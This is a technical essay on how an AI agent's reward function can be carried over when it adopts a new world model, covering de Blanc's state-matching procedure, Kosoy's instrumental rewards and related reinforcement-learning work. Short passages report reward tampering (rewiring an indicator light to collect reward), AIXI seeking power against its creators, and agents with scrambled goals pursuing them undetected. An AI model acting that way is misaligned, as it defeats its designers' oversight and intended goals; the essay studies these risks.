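# Reward functions defined in every ontology, and whether one can be derived from a reward defined in a single ontology

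## Rewards, ontologies and the question

An artificial agent that plans needs a model of its surroundings to predict what its actions will bring about, and a goal to rank the results. Designers commonly write the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the model, and build the agent to seek a high total over time. This works while the model stays the same. But an agent that learns may replace its model with a better one that has different states, and the old reward function assigns no number to any of them. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

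One of his cases is an agent that knows classical physics and has to hold a region of space at a set temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the designer can write the reward in terms of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not sharply defined objects and may have no term. The designer still wants the same thing, but the reward function has lost its input. Physicists did carry temperature over into quantum theory, so a good answer exists in this case. The difficulty is stating a procedure that finds such answers without a physicist to judge them.

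### States, histories and mixtures

An ontology is the set of states an agent uses to model its environment, together with the rules that link those states to its actions and observations. For example, a room might be either warm or cold. The agent can heat or wait, and it sees only whether an indicator light is on. Heating leaves the room warm with probability 0.8, whatever its previous state, and waiting changes nothing. After each action, the light is on with probability 0.9 if the room is warm and 0.1 if it is cold.

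This small ontology is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model whose hidden states change with the agent's actions and produce the agent's observations. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the room reached that state. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) builds a POMDP from finite sets of states, actions and observations, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state and observation, and a reward function R from states to numbers between 0 and 1. This definition differs from the textbook one only in that the agent need not perceive the value of R. If R(warm) = 1 and R(cold) = 0 in the room, the light is only evidence about the reward.

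A history is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far, such as "heat, on, wait, off". A mixture of states is a set of states with a probability for each. After the agent heats the room and before it looks at the light, its situation is a mixture of warm with probability 0.8 and cold with probability 0.2, and the expected reward is 0.8. Many authors, including de Blanc, use the term "utility function". Some mean a number for each state, as above, while others mean a number for a whole history, the usual example being the sum of the rewards along the way.

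### The question of 2019

Kosoy's essay avoids de Blanc's problem by describing rewards that every ontology inherits automatically. These rewards depend on what an agent could observe from a state onwards (its "instrumental state"), not on the state's name in a particular model. But people write rewards in the models they understand, so Kosoy asked how one might extend a reward on a single POMDP to one that every ontology inherits. She sketched a few approaches and left them to future research.

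De Blanc's procedure translates a reward from one old model to one new model by looking for a map between their states. A third model needs a new map, and the maps need not agree with each other. An agent undecided between two new models could therefore assign different values to two states, one in each model, that lead to exactly the same observations whatever the agent does. This cannot happen with a reward that all models inherit. Kosoy did not know whether de Blanc's procedure ever yields such a reward, and saw no reason why it should.

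The two projects still have much in common. De Blanc wanted the designer's reward translated into all the other ontologies before anyone switches the agent on. At the end of his paper, he also suggested that one could replace the separate models with a single large one, assign utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. Kosoy's question has this form, where the large model is the space of everything an environment could show the agent, and the original ontology picks out a few points in it.

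### Putting the reward on observations

The simplest escape needs no translation. An agent may change its states as often as it likes while its actions and observations stay the same, so a reward written on observations survives every change of model. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, each percept that reaches the agent consists of an observation and a reward, and the agent maximises the expected sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted. Its hypotheses, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, are all computable environments and reward functions, with exponentially more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI does not collect the highest reward in each separate environment, but no other agent does better on the weighted average. For such an agent a change of ontology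 is just a shift of probability from some programs to others, and the reward channel reads the same throughout. (No computer can run AIXI, which serves as an ideal and not as a design.)

De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. He would rather write the goal into the agent's utility function than leave it in an external system that the agent may seek to manipulate. In the room example, the agent is rewarded when the light is on, so it can earn the reward by warming the room or by rewiring the light. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) later formally studied when a reinforcement learning agent gains an instrumental goal (one it pursues as a means to its reward) of tampering with the process that produces the reward, and which designs remove that goal.

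A designer can generalize the scheme while still defining utility on observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives the general form, a function from histories to numbers between 0 and 1, with AIXI's reward as one case. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to any continuous utility function on histories, partly because of the argument that a drive for reward would lead AIXI to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. These more general functions still assign the same utility to two worlds that produce the same history.

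Even histories do not determine every value. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict a history only up to a point, and someone has to decide what the missing part is worth. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction ends before the reward arrives with probability 1/2. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2^−t. If the agent earns nothing after the interaction ends, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the probabilities are instead rescaled so that the interaction always continues, always choosing action 2 is worth 2 and becomes the better option. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability coincides with a chance of death.

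### Replacing a hidden reward by its expected value

A more careful workaround keeps the hidden reward in view. The designer states it on hidden states, and the agent replaces it, after each history, by its expected value given that history:

r(h) = E[ R(s) | h ].

Suppose the agent heats the room and the light comes on. The translated reward is the probability that the room is warm, which is 0.8 × 0.9 divided by 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.97. If the light stays off, the translated reward is about 0.31. The light comes on 74% of the time, so the weighted average of the two values is 0.8, exactly the expected reward before the agent looked. Kosoy shows that every policy (a way of choosing actions from histories) has the same expected total under the translated reward as under the hidden one. An agent that only wants the best plan according to its own prior can therefore use the translated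 reward without losing anything.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, Kosoy returns to the matter and raises three objections to the workaround.

Efficient planning and learning depend on assumptions about the reward, and those that are natural for the hidden reward may fail for the translated one. The hidden reward in the room consists of two numbers, one for each state. The translated reward is a function of the whole history, and with two actions and two observations there are more than a million histories of ten steps. The prior may give this function enough structure to make it manageable, but she argues that one cannot find out without a theory that covers both rewards.

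Regret guarantees do not carry over either. In learning theory, an agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start. The translated reward averages over the possible environments, whereas a regret guarantee has to hold in a particular one. In an example from the 2019 essay, there is a good state with reward 1, a bad state with reward 0 and a starting state with reward 1/2. One of two actions always leads to the good state and the other always leads to the bad one, but the agent does not know which is which, and it receives the same blank observation forever. If each possibility has probability 1/2, the translated reward is 1/2 after every history. With a discount factor γ, its total is 1/2 × 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the agent has no regret by this measure. But an agent that knew the environment would collect 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ) of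 the hidden reward. At γ = 0.9 the two totals are 5 and 9.5, so the agent loses nearly half of what it could have had.

The remaining objection arises when there is more than one agent. If one agent sees an indicator light and another sees a camera picture, their translated rewards are functions on different sets of histories, and no natural prior covers both. It is then impossible to say that the two agents want the same thing, although both may have started from R(warm) = 1. The objection also applies to the inherited rewards of 2019, which assume a fixed set of actions and observations, as does de Blanc's procedure.

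If an agent changes its ontology, the designer must also choose which model to use for computing the expected value. Computing it once with the original model gives every history a number that carries over to every later ontology, but that number ignores what the agent learns afterward. Suppose the agent discovers that a faulty wire always keeps the light on. The translated reward after "heat, on" is still 0.97, so the agent goes on collecting reward for a light that it knows to be broken. To compute the expected value with the new model instead, the agent needs the probability of "warm" given a state of the new model, which is the translation it was missing.

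### Five tests for a derived reward

A procedure that uses a reward defined in one ontology to derive a reward for new ontologies can fail in several separate ways, and five tests detect these failures.

1. The derived reward agrees with the original on every state of the original ontology.
2. It gives a value to every state of every new model with the same actions and observations.
3. It is consistent under mixtures. Suppose a new model has a state "lukewarm" from which every way of acting leads to the same observations, with the same probabilities, as a fair coin flip between warm and cold. Its reward must then be 1/2. With any other value the reward would depend on something that no experiment could reveal. For the same reason, two states that no experiment can tell apart must have equal rewards.
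4. It is learnable. A set of possible environments is learnable when some agent's average regret goes to zero whichever of them is the true one.
5. It fits what the designer meant. No theorem can certify this, and authors mostly check it by intuition on small cases.

The tests can conflict. In the example with the blank observation, agreement requires rewards of 1 and 0 for the good and bad states, while consistency requires equal rewards because the agent can never observe a difference between them. Such conflicts also occur outside contrived examples. *Predictive state representations* are models that drop hidden states and keep only the probabilities of future observations. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a model to reproduce the rewards of a POMDP exactly. It reports that a non-trivial number of the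 POMDPs in a well-known repository fail this condition, so their rewards can only be approximated.

Learnability can conflict with what the designer meant. Kosoy imagines a robot bodyguard that can save a person only by stopping the bullets with its own body. If a dead agent receives one special observation forever, then all deaths have the same observable consequences, and a reward based on those consequences must value them equally, whether or not the person lives. The designer could add many "dead" states with different rewards, which would permit self-sacrifice in the right circumstances but remove any guarantee about learning. Kosoy thought that an external adviser who knows the dangers might restore the guarantee, and left the proof for later. Learnability is hard to achieve even when the agent perceives its reward. AIXI does not achieve it, because its hypotheses include pairs of environments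 in which one action leads irreversibly to a good outcome and the other to a bad one, and the action that is good in one environment is bad in the other.

Some authors would drop or weaken one of the tests. De Blanc requires that a translation depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states are irrelevant. That rule is reasonable for a mathematician, but it ignores what a designer meant by naming a state "warm". Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, disputes the demand for a value everywhere, at least if that means a value for every fully specified world. He prefers a framework in which an agent assigns values to events, such as "the room is warm tonight", and keeps these values coherent with one another as it learns. This framework does not require complete descriptions of the world, so there need not be a function on them to translate.

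## Matching the states of two models

De Blanc gives values to the states of a new model by finding which states of the old model they most resemble. Two states are alike if the same actions lead from them to similar states and produce similar observations. A computer can search for the best match, so nobody has to interpret the new model by hand.

### The procedure

Both models must be finite state models, which are POMDPs that have no reward and in which each observation depends only on the state the model has just reached. A transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and an output matrix A describe such a model completely. Column j of Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state when the present state is j, and column j of A gives the probabilities of the observations in state j. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and the new model, which have n₀ and n₁ states.

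The procedure has four steps.

1. The designer writes a utility function U on the states of the old model.
2. A program looks for a stochastic map φ from new states to old ones. It sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, so it is an n₀ × n₁ matrix whose columns sum to 1.
3. Together with φ, the program looks for a map from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.
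4. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by φ. This is the composition U∘φ, or the matrix product Uφ if U is a row of numbers.

De Blanc has three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic (the same apart from the labels), φ should be an isomorphism, which pairs each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. Only the third requirement matters much in practice, since an agent has no reason to replace its model with a relabelled copy. De Blanc expects near-isomorphism to be common, because two models of the same reality should both resemble that reality and therefore each other. This seems optimistic for his example of classical and quantum physics, which agree on many predictions but have very different states.

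He borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science to measure how close a pair of maps comes to an isomorphism. Two models are bisimilar if each can stand in for the other. One can predict what action x does in the new model by translating the current state into the old model with φ, applying T₀ˣ there, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. If the match is good, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ is close to T₁ˣ. The predicted observations should agree as well, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same should hold with the models exchanged.

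"Close" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q approximates a distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ).

It is zero when the two are equal. If P makes an outcome certain and Q gives that outcome probability q, the divergence is −ln q, which is 0.69 for q = 1/2 and infinite for q = 0. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns, with the models' own matrices as P and the translated ones as Q. The program then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

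Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The paper's printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the output terms. These products are not defined in general, because A₀ maps states to observations and φ⁻¹ acts only on states. The version above follows the paper's prose instead.

### A corridor with one more location

The paper's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four locations. It can move left or right, and at either end a move into the wall leaves it where it is. It sees whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The old model is:

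```
T₀ (left)    T₀ (right)   A₀
1 1 0 0      0 0 0 0      1 0 0 0
0 0 1 0      1 0 0 0      0 1 1 0
0 0 0 1      0 1 0 0      0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0      0 0 1 1
```

Column 3 of the "left" matrix has its 1 in row 2, for instance, because a step left from location 3 leads to location 2. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations:

```
T₁ (left)     T₁ (right)    A₁
1 1 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0     1 0 0 0 0
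0 0 1 0 0     1 0 0 0 0     0 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 1 0     0 1 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 1     0 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 1 1
```

De Blanc searched by hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that lower the total divergence. The best φ from 10 runs was:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
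| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends match the ends, their neighbours match the neighbours, and the new middle location is about half old location 2 and half old location 3. The middle is split because no old location matches it exactly. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) defines an exact match, called a homomorphism. Each state must produce the same observation as its counterpart, and each action must have the same probability of reaching a group of states that share a counterpart as it has of reaching that counterpart in the other model. In the corridor, a step left from the middle leads to new location 2, which matches old location 2, so the middle would have to match old location 3. But a step right leads to new location 4, which matches old location 3, so the middle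 would also have to match old location 2.

If an exact match did exist, every way of acting would earn the same expected total under the translated utility as under the original. Zhang and colleagues prove general results about what carries over along homomorphisms, covering value functions, safety conditions and measures of distance between states. They call this form of matching deliberately strong, and many useful simplifications of a model do not satisfy it.

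The map back, φ⁻¹, is less tidy. Old location 2 goes to new location 2 with probability 0.715, to the middle with 0.270 and to the left end with 0.014. Old location 3 goes to new location 4 with probability 0.715 and to the middle with 0.283. Some spreading is unavoidable. Every new location is reachable, and the divergence is infinite if a prediction rules out something that does happen, so φ⁻¹ must give all five new locations some probability. It has only four columns, so at least one column must cover more than one location.

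De Blanc remarks that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to the identity matrix, which would mean that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is a fair description of φφ⁻¹, in which old locations 2 and 3 return to themselves with probabilities 0.851 and 0.856. (One printed entry of that matrix, 0.137, should be 0.001.) It is less accurate for φ⁻¹φ, in which the new middle location returns to itself with probability only 0.276. Some loss is unavoidable in φ⁻¹φ because it maps five states to four and back.

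The agent's goal in the paper is to stand at the right end, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying by φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the goal translates exactly. This is also the easiest goal to translate, because the agent can see when it is at the right end, and observations alone determine which states in the two models match.

A goal one step from the right end is harder. Now U = (0, 0, 1, 0), and the translated utility is the third row of φ:

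(0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0).

The best location is still one step from the right end, but the agent now gets nearly half of the full value for standing in the middle. The agent can only move left or right, so it cannot stand still except at the ends. In the old corridor it had to pace back and forth, and it earned 1 on every second step whichever side of the goal it used. In the new corridor it earns an average of 0.748 per step by pacing between locations 3 and 4, but only 0.5 by pacing between locations 4 and 5. It therefore now prefers to pace on the left side of the goal, although its designer never gave it that preference.

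The agent knows that it is in the middle of a five-location corridor. The 0.496 measures only how well that place fits the descriptions of old locations 2 and 3, which the agent no longer believes. It is not an expected value for an agent unsure which of those two locations it is in, although it looks like one.

A utility function that rises evenly along the corridor in the old model becomes uneven in the new one. If the old locations have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones get 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3, so the two middle steps each add about half as much utility as the outer ones. A designer might have preferred 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3, but would have to add a preference for smooth utility functions, which neither model contains.

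### Where the matching breaks down

Different random starts led the program to different local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves. Each pair gives the agent a different utility function, and taking the best of 10 runs gives little assurance of finding the best pair for a larger model. With the output terms corrected as above, the published maps are not quite a local optimum, because moving the 0.014 in φ⁻¹ from new location 1 to new location 2 lowers the total divergence from about 6.88 to 6.82.

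The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of states. The two maps have 40 entries in the corridor and 2 million for a pair of models with 1,000 states each, and a model built from 30 yes-or-no variables has over a billion states. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is not tractable for large ontologies. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, show that a related problem, finding a model's symmetries, is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic. They add that standard graph solvers do well in the average case.

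De Blanc keeps the actions and observations fixed, and leaves replaced sensors and motors, time steps of different lengths, and continuous models to others. The fixed labels on actions and observations are important because without them, the corridor's mirror image would fit just as well, and a goal at the right end could turn into a goal at the left end.

Some states remain indistinguishable even with the labels in place. Suppose a coin lies under a cup that the agent can never lift, and the designer has assigned 1 to heads and 0 to tails. Exchanging heads and tails does not change the matrices. If the new model is an exact copy of the old one, a φ that swaps the two states and a φ that keeps them in place both have zero divergence, so the random start determines whether the agent ends up valuing heads or tails. Reading the labels would fix this, but de Blanc's first requirement rules it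 out. The objective also does not guarantee that a new state has the same value as a mixture of other states that no experiment could distinguish from it.

Research on optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, has established this limit precisely in a related setting. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares two spaces using only the relations between points within each. *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality* (2026) proves that a perfect matching of this kind is unique exactly when the original space has no symmetry other than leaving every point in place. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021) applied the distance to agents that learn from an expert with a different body. Under its conditions, the method recovers an optimal policy only up to an isometry, a transformation that preserves all distances. Reflection is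 an isometry, so the learner may perform a mirror image of the correct behavior.

### State matching in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied similar maps, but mostly to reuse what an agent learned in one task when it faces another. They usually work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are like POMDPs except that the agent sees the state. Before de Blanc's paper, Sorg and Singh (2009) used stochastic maps between MDPs in *Transfer via Soft Homomorphisms* because two tasks seldom match perfectly. They pointed out that continuous probabilities make it possible to find good maps in polynomial time. In their framework, however, each task comes with its own reward function.

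The same condition limits the best-developed way of measuring how well two states match. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no question of whether two states are bisimilar with a distance. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to states of two different MDPs. To compare action a in state s of one model with action a′ in state s′ of the other, they compute

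|R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a′)| + γW,

where W is the least cost of turning one distribution over next states into the other, and the cost is again the distance between states. The distance between s and s′ comes from comparing each action with its closest counterpart and taking the worst case. Suppose an agent takes an optimal policy from the old model and treats each new state as the nearest old one. With suitably matched actions, it loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance it had to bridge. The bound held in 100 trials at each of three discount factors, on random models with 20 states.

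The problem for an agent with a new ontology is that it lacks R₂, the reward in the new model. It could substitute U∘φ for R₂ and use the bound to see how well its old plans would still work, but this would take the translation for granted. Comparing something other than rewards is more promising. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) treats the metric as an optimal transport distance in which the difference in rewards is one choice of cost. If the cost were instead the difference in observations, the distance would need no reward in either model and would measure much the same thing as de Blanc's objective.

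*Learning to Undo* (Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to his project, since its agent receives no reward in the new task. The paper assumes that the two tasks differ only in how the agent perceives them, for example through a camera instead of position sensors. An unknown "undo map" turns each new perception into the old one. To find this map, the algorithm runs the same sequence of actions, fixed in advance, in both tasks and compares the averages (and sometimes the spreads) of the agent's perceptions at each step. It adjusts a neural network until the statistics of the translated perceptions match those from the old task. The agent can then apply its old policy to the translated perceptions. It could apply an old reward function in the same way, which would again give U∘φ, where φ sends each new perception to a single old one.

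This removes one of de Blanc's restrictions, because the observations may now differ, though the actions must stay the same. It also works from samples, without transition matrices. Suppose the undo map is linear, the best achievable totals are linear in the old features, and the actions explore the features well. Then the loss falls roughly as d√(H/n), where d is the number of new features, H the length of a run and n the number of runs. Learning from scratch under comparable assumptions can take exponentially many samples. Mahajan and colleagues tested the method on simulated locomotion tasks and simplified Atari games, where they changed the frame of reference, multiplied the number of sensor readings by ten or replaced sensors with pixels. The method consistently needed fewer samples than learning from scratch, often by a factor of ten.

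They also tested what happens when no exact map exists. The task was to balance a pole on a cart, and the agent had to move from sensor readings to images. The researchers blacked out random pixels or sometimes repeated the previous image in place of the current one. Average returns were as follows:

| Change to the images | 12,500 samples | 50,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None (an exact map exists) | 86 | 119 |
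| 5% of pixels blacked out | 79 | 107 |
| 10% of pixels blacked out | 70 | 91 |
| 1% of images repeated | 91 | 112 |
| 10% of images repeated | 48 | 58 |

The gradual decline is encouraging, but these disturbances only blur a world whose dynamics stay the same, whereas the corridor's extra location changes the dynamics. The researchers also removed the cart's absolute position and velocity from the old task before they began, because the images do not reveal them. A reward that depended on the cart's position could not have been carried over, since nothing in the images corresponds to it.

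Matching statistics does not resolve symmetries either. If a visible coin shows heads half the time and no action affects it, an undo map that swaps heads and tails reproduces every average. *ASPECT* (2026) uses language to guide the transfer, an approach that de Blanc ruled out. It splits each state into structural and semantic parts and translates only the semantic part. Its definition of an exact match requires the reward of a new state to equal the old reward of the state it maps to.

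An agent may not need to match whole states, since it only needs their rewards. *Reward as Observation* (2026) compared the two options on another cart-and-pole task in which the agent moved from state readings to images. With 100,000 samples, the researchers trained one network to estimate the full state from an image and another to estimate only the reward. The score of a policy that relied on the estimated state fell from 915 to 189, about the level of random actions, while the score of a policy that relied on the estimated reward fell only from 836 to 735. But the training was supervised, so someone had to supply the correct rewards for the images. An agent in an ontological crisis has no such labels, and de Blanc's method avoids the need for them by matching states.

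### Does an agent ever abandon its ontology?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, rated the ways a translation could go wrong by how dangerous they would be. He thought it very unlikely that an agent would find the world incomprehensible, since its own observations had prompted the change, and saw no danger in that case. If the change scrambled the utility function so that no action affected it, he expected the agent to become inactive and rated the danger low. If the agent's actions could still affect the scrambled function, he rated the danger very high, although people might notice the change. He considered the old utility function with a lot of noise added the most dangerous case, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal and the error would be hard to detect. A little noise was somewhat less dangerous, since some built-in precautions might survive. The corridor agent, which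 came to value the middle location, is a harmless example of this last kind of error.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted the rating for inactive agents. He thought an agent whose values were very hard to influence would more likely gather resources, or gamble on improbable worlds where it could influence them. Armstrong replied that he had meant values that were impossible to influence, not merely hard to influence.

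Christiano mainly objected to the idea of a crisis itself. If designers specify a prior and a utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology, because every hypothesis it can consider belongs to it. Surprising evidence will either leave the agent more and more confused or lead it to model its observations with the states it already has. In both cases the utility function applies unchanged, although it may no longer correspond to reality as the designers intended. Christiano also thought it unlikely that anyone would build an agent this way.

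The corridor illustrates both outcomes. Suppose the agent's prior contains only corridors with four locations, in which a move occasionally fails. Crossing the corridor always takes four moves where three should be enough, so the agent has to believe that exactly one move fails on every crossing. It grows more confused, but it still knows the value of the right end. Now suppose the prior also contains corridors in which one of the four locations takes two moves to cross. Such a corridor fits the evidence perfectly whether the middle is part of location 2 or location 3. If the goal is location 3, the value of the middle is the probability that it belongs to location 3. With equal priors this is 0.5, almost exactly the value that de Blanc's program found.

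The objection is therefore correct for an agent with a fixed set of hypotheses and a utility function defined on all of them. Such an agent needs no φ, but the choice that would have been made in defining φ is now implicit in the prior. The designers made that choice when they decided how likely each reading of the old terms was, probably without considering the middle of a five-location corridor.

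The objection has less force for other designs. The agent de Blanc had in mind for practical use has many ontologies and a utility function written for only one of them. It never switches ontologies either, but it cannot evaluate most of its hypotheses until someone has translated the utility function. Designers may also replace an agent's model themselves, as de Blanc imagines them doing with the agent that knows classical physics. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent learns a model first and only then searches it for whatever its utility function mentions. In the paper's example, utility is 1 when "John Smith" is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to recognise both the man and his health among the variables it has learned, and there may be no variable that fits the description.

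## Rewards defined by the result of an experiment

De Blanc's procedure compares the states of one model with those of another. Kosoy's inherited rewards don't require this comparison, because she describes each state by what an agent could find out from it by experiment.

### A reward that no agent can learn to earn

Kosoy starts from the example with the blank observation. In this example, the good state is s₊, the bad state is s₋, and the two actions are a₊ and a₋. Under hypothesis T₊, action a₊ always leads to s₊ and a₋ always leads to s₋. Under hypothesis T₋, a₊ always leads to s₋ and a₋ always leads to s₊.

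Let p be the probability that the agent chooses a₊ at a given step. The agent sees the same thing under both hypotheses, so p is the same under both. The expected next reward is p if T₊ is true and 1 − p if T₋ is true, while an agent that knew which was true would get 1. The expected losses are therefore 1 − p and p, which average 1/2 at every step, whatever the policy.

The agent in this example fails to learn because s₋ and s₊ are only labels in a model, with different rewards but no observable difference between them. Agents often fail to learn because of traps, which are mistakes they cannot undo, but this example has none, since the agent can move between s₋ and s₊ at any time. Kosoy contrasts this example with a donor who pays to protect strangers from malaria. The donor may never see the result, but the strangers exist and someone can measure how they are doing.

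Researchers have since drawn similar distinctions for monitored Markov decision processes, in which a separate process (the monitor) determines whether the agent sees its reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem solvable if some policy is optimal for all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart, and unsolvable otherwise. It calls an unsolvable problem hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of those functions, as happens when rewards are never observable. If T₊ and T₋ count as two reward functions on the actions, Kosoy's example is unsolvable but not hopeless, because alternating between the actions is optimal under neither.

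*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) accepts such problems and lowers the standard to a minimax criterion, under which the agent seeks the best worst-case result. Kosoy instead restricts the rewards so that any difference in reward comes with a difference the agent could observe.

### Instrumental states

An instrumental state contains the probabilities of everything the agent could observe from now on, for every way of acting. Kosoy builds it up one step at a time. The set IS₀ has a single point, because there is nothing to predict over zero steps. A point of ISₙ₊₁ specifies two things for each action:

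- the probability of each observation
- for each observation that can occur, the point of ISₙ that comes next

In the room with the indicator light, the one-step state of "warm" consists of two numbers, the probability that the light comes on if the agent heats (0.74) and if it waits (0.9). For "cold" the numbers are 0.74 and 0.1. The two-step state of "warm" also includes the probabilities for the next step. If the agent waits and the light comes on, the room is still warm, so the same two numbers apply again. If the agent heats and the light comes on, the room is warm with probability 0.97, and if the agent then waits, the light comes on with probability about 0.88.

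These trees grow quickly. With two actions and two observations, a one-step state takes 2 numbers to specify, a two-step state takes 10 and a three-step state takes 42. A full instrumental state has a tree for every number of steps, each consistent with the shorter ones. The full state amounts to a complete environment, because it gives the probability of the next observation after any history and action.

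Kosoy's definition stores each state that follows an observation multiplied by the probability of that observation, along with the probability itself. The multiplication is needed because the states after an observation do not average in the same proportions as the states before it. Suppose a fair coin flip has decided whether the room is warm or cold, and the agent waits and sees the light on. The agent should now believe "warm" with probability 0.9, not 0.5. The products do average correctly. In the example, half of 0.9 × warm plus half of 0.1 × cold equals 0.5 × (0.9 × warm + 0.1 × cold), where 0.5 is the probability of seeing the light on.

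Kosoy proves two facts about the result. If two instrumental states differ, some policy produces histories with different probabilities depending on which state it starts from, so an agent could tell the states apart statistically by repeating an experiment. Also, a weighted average of two instrumental states behaves exactly like a lottery between them, whatever the agent does.

### Why mixtures restrict the reward

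The one-step states with two actions and two observations form a square whose coordinates are the probabilities that the light comes on after heating and after waiting. At the four corners, the light is always on, always off, on only after heating, or on only after waiting.

The center of the square is an even mixture of "always on" and "always off", and also of "on only after heating" and "on only after waiting". In both cases the light comes on half the time whatever the agent does, so an agent with only one step cannot find out which lottery took place.

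Now suppose a designer wants the agent to have control over the light. The designer gives reward 1 to the two corners where the light depends on the action and 0 to the other two. The center then has an expected reward of 0 according to the first mixture and 1 according to the second. A reward that avoids this contradiction must satisfy

R(always on) + R(always off) = R(on only after heating) + R(on only after waiting).

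The designer can choose three of the corners freely, and those three determine the fourth. This restriction makes sense because control over the light depends on what both actions would do, and the agent can try only one of them.

The designer can have this reward if the agent gets two steps and the light follows the same rule in both. The agent heats once, waits once and scores 1 if the light changes. The average score is 1 for the two rules in which the light depends on the action and 0 for the other two. The two mixtures are now different points because two steps are enough to distinguish them.

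The square appears because the agent must choose between experiments. If the agent has only one action, the n-step states are the probability distributions over sequences of n observations. Each distribution can be written in only one way as a mixture of sequences that occur with certainty, so the restriction does not arise.

### A value for every state of every model

An instrumental reward function is a continuous affine function R on the instrumental states. "Affine" means that for any two states μ and ν and any probability p,

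R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(ν).

Kosoy justifies this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent with consistent preferences values a lottery at the average value of its prizes. A mixture of instrumental states is empirically the same as a lottery, so it should have the same value.

Continuity limits how much the distant future can matter. For example, the probability that the light ever comes on if the agent keeps waiting is affine but not continuous. It is 1 if the light first comes on at step n, however large n is, and 0 if the light never comes on, even though the two cases look the same for the first n − 1 steps. An agent that has only seen the light off would therefore never know when to stop waiting.

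A reward of this kind applies to any POMDP. The model's transition rule T determines what could follow each state s, and so gives s an instrumental state, which Kosoy writes I_T(s). The reward of s is R(I_T(s)). This definition doesn't require comparing the model with an earlier one or interpreting the names of its states.

For the room, one such reward is

R(μ) = 1.25 × P(light on after waiting) − 0.125.

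It gives 1.25 × 0.9 − 0.125 = 1 for "warm" and 1.25 × 0.1 − 0.125 = 0 for "cold", as the designer wanted. If a new model has a "lukewarm" state halfway between the two, that state automatically gets a reward of 1/2, as the test of consistency requires. The reward is the same whether the new model describes the state with a thermometer, the movement of atoms or an arbitrary number.

The new model may also contain a state in which a faulty wire keeps the light on forever. That state gets a reward of 1.125, more than a warm room gets. So a reward can be consistent across all models and still miss what the designer meant. A longer experiment could detect the fault, since in a warm room the light goes off now and then. Choosing among the many rewards that agree on "warm" and "cold" is a separate problem.

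### Rewards and experiments

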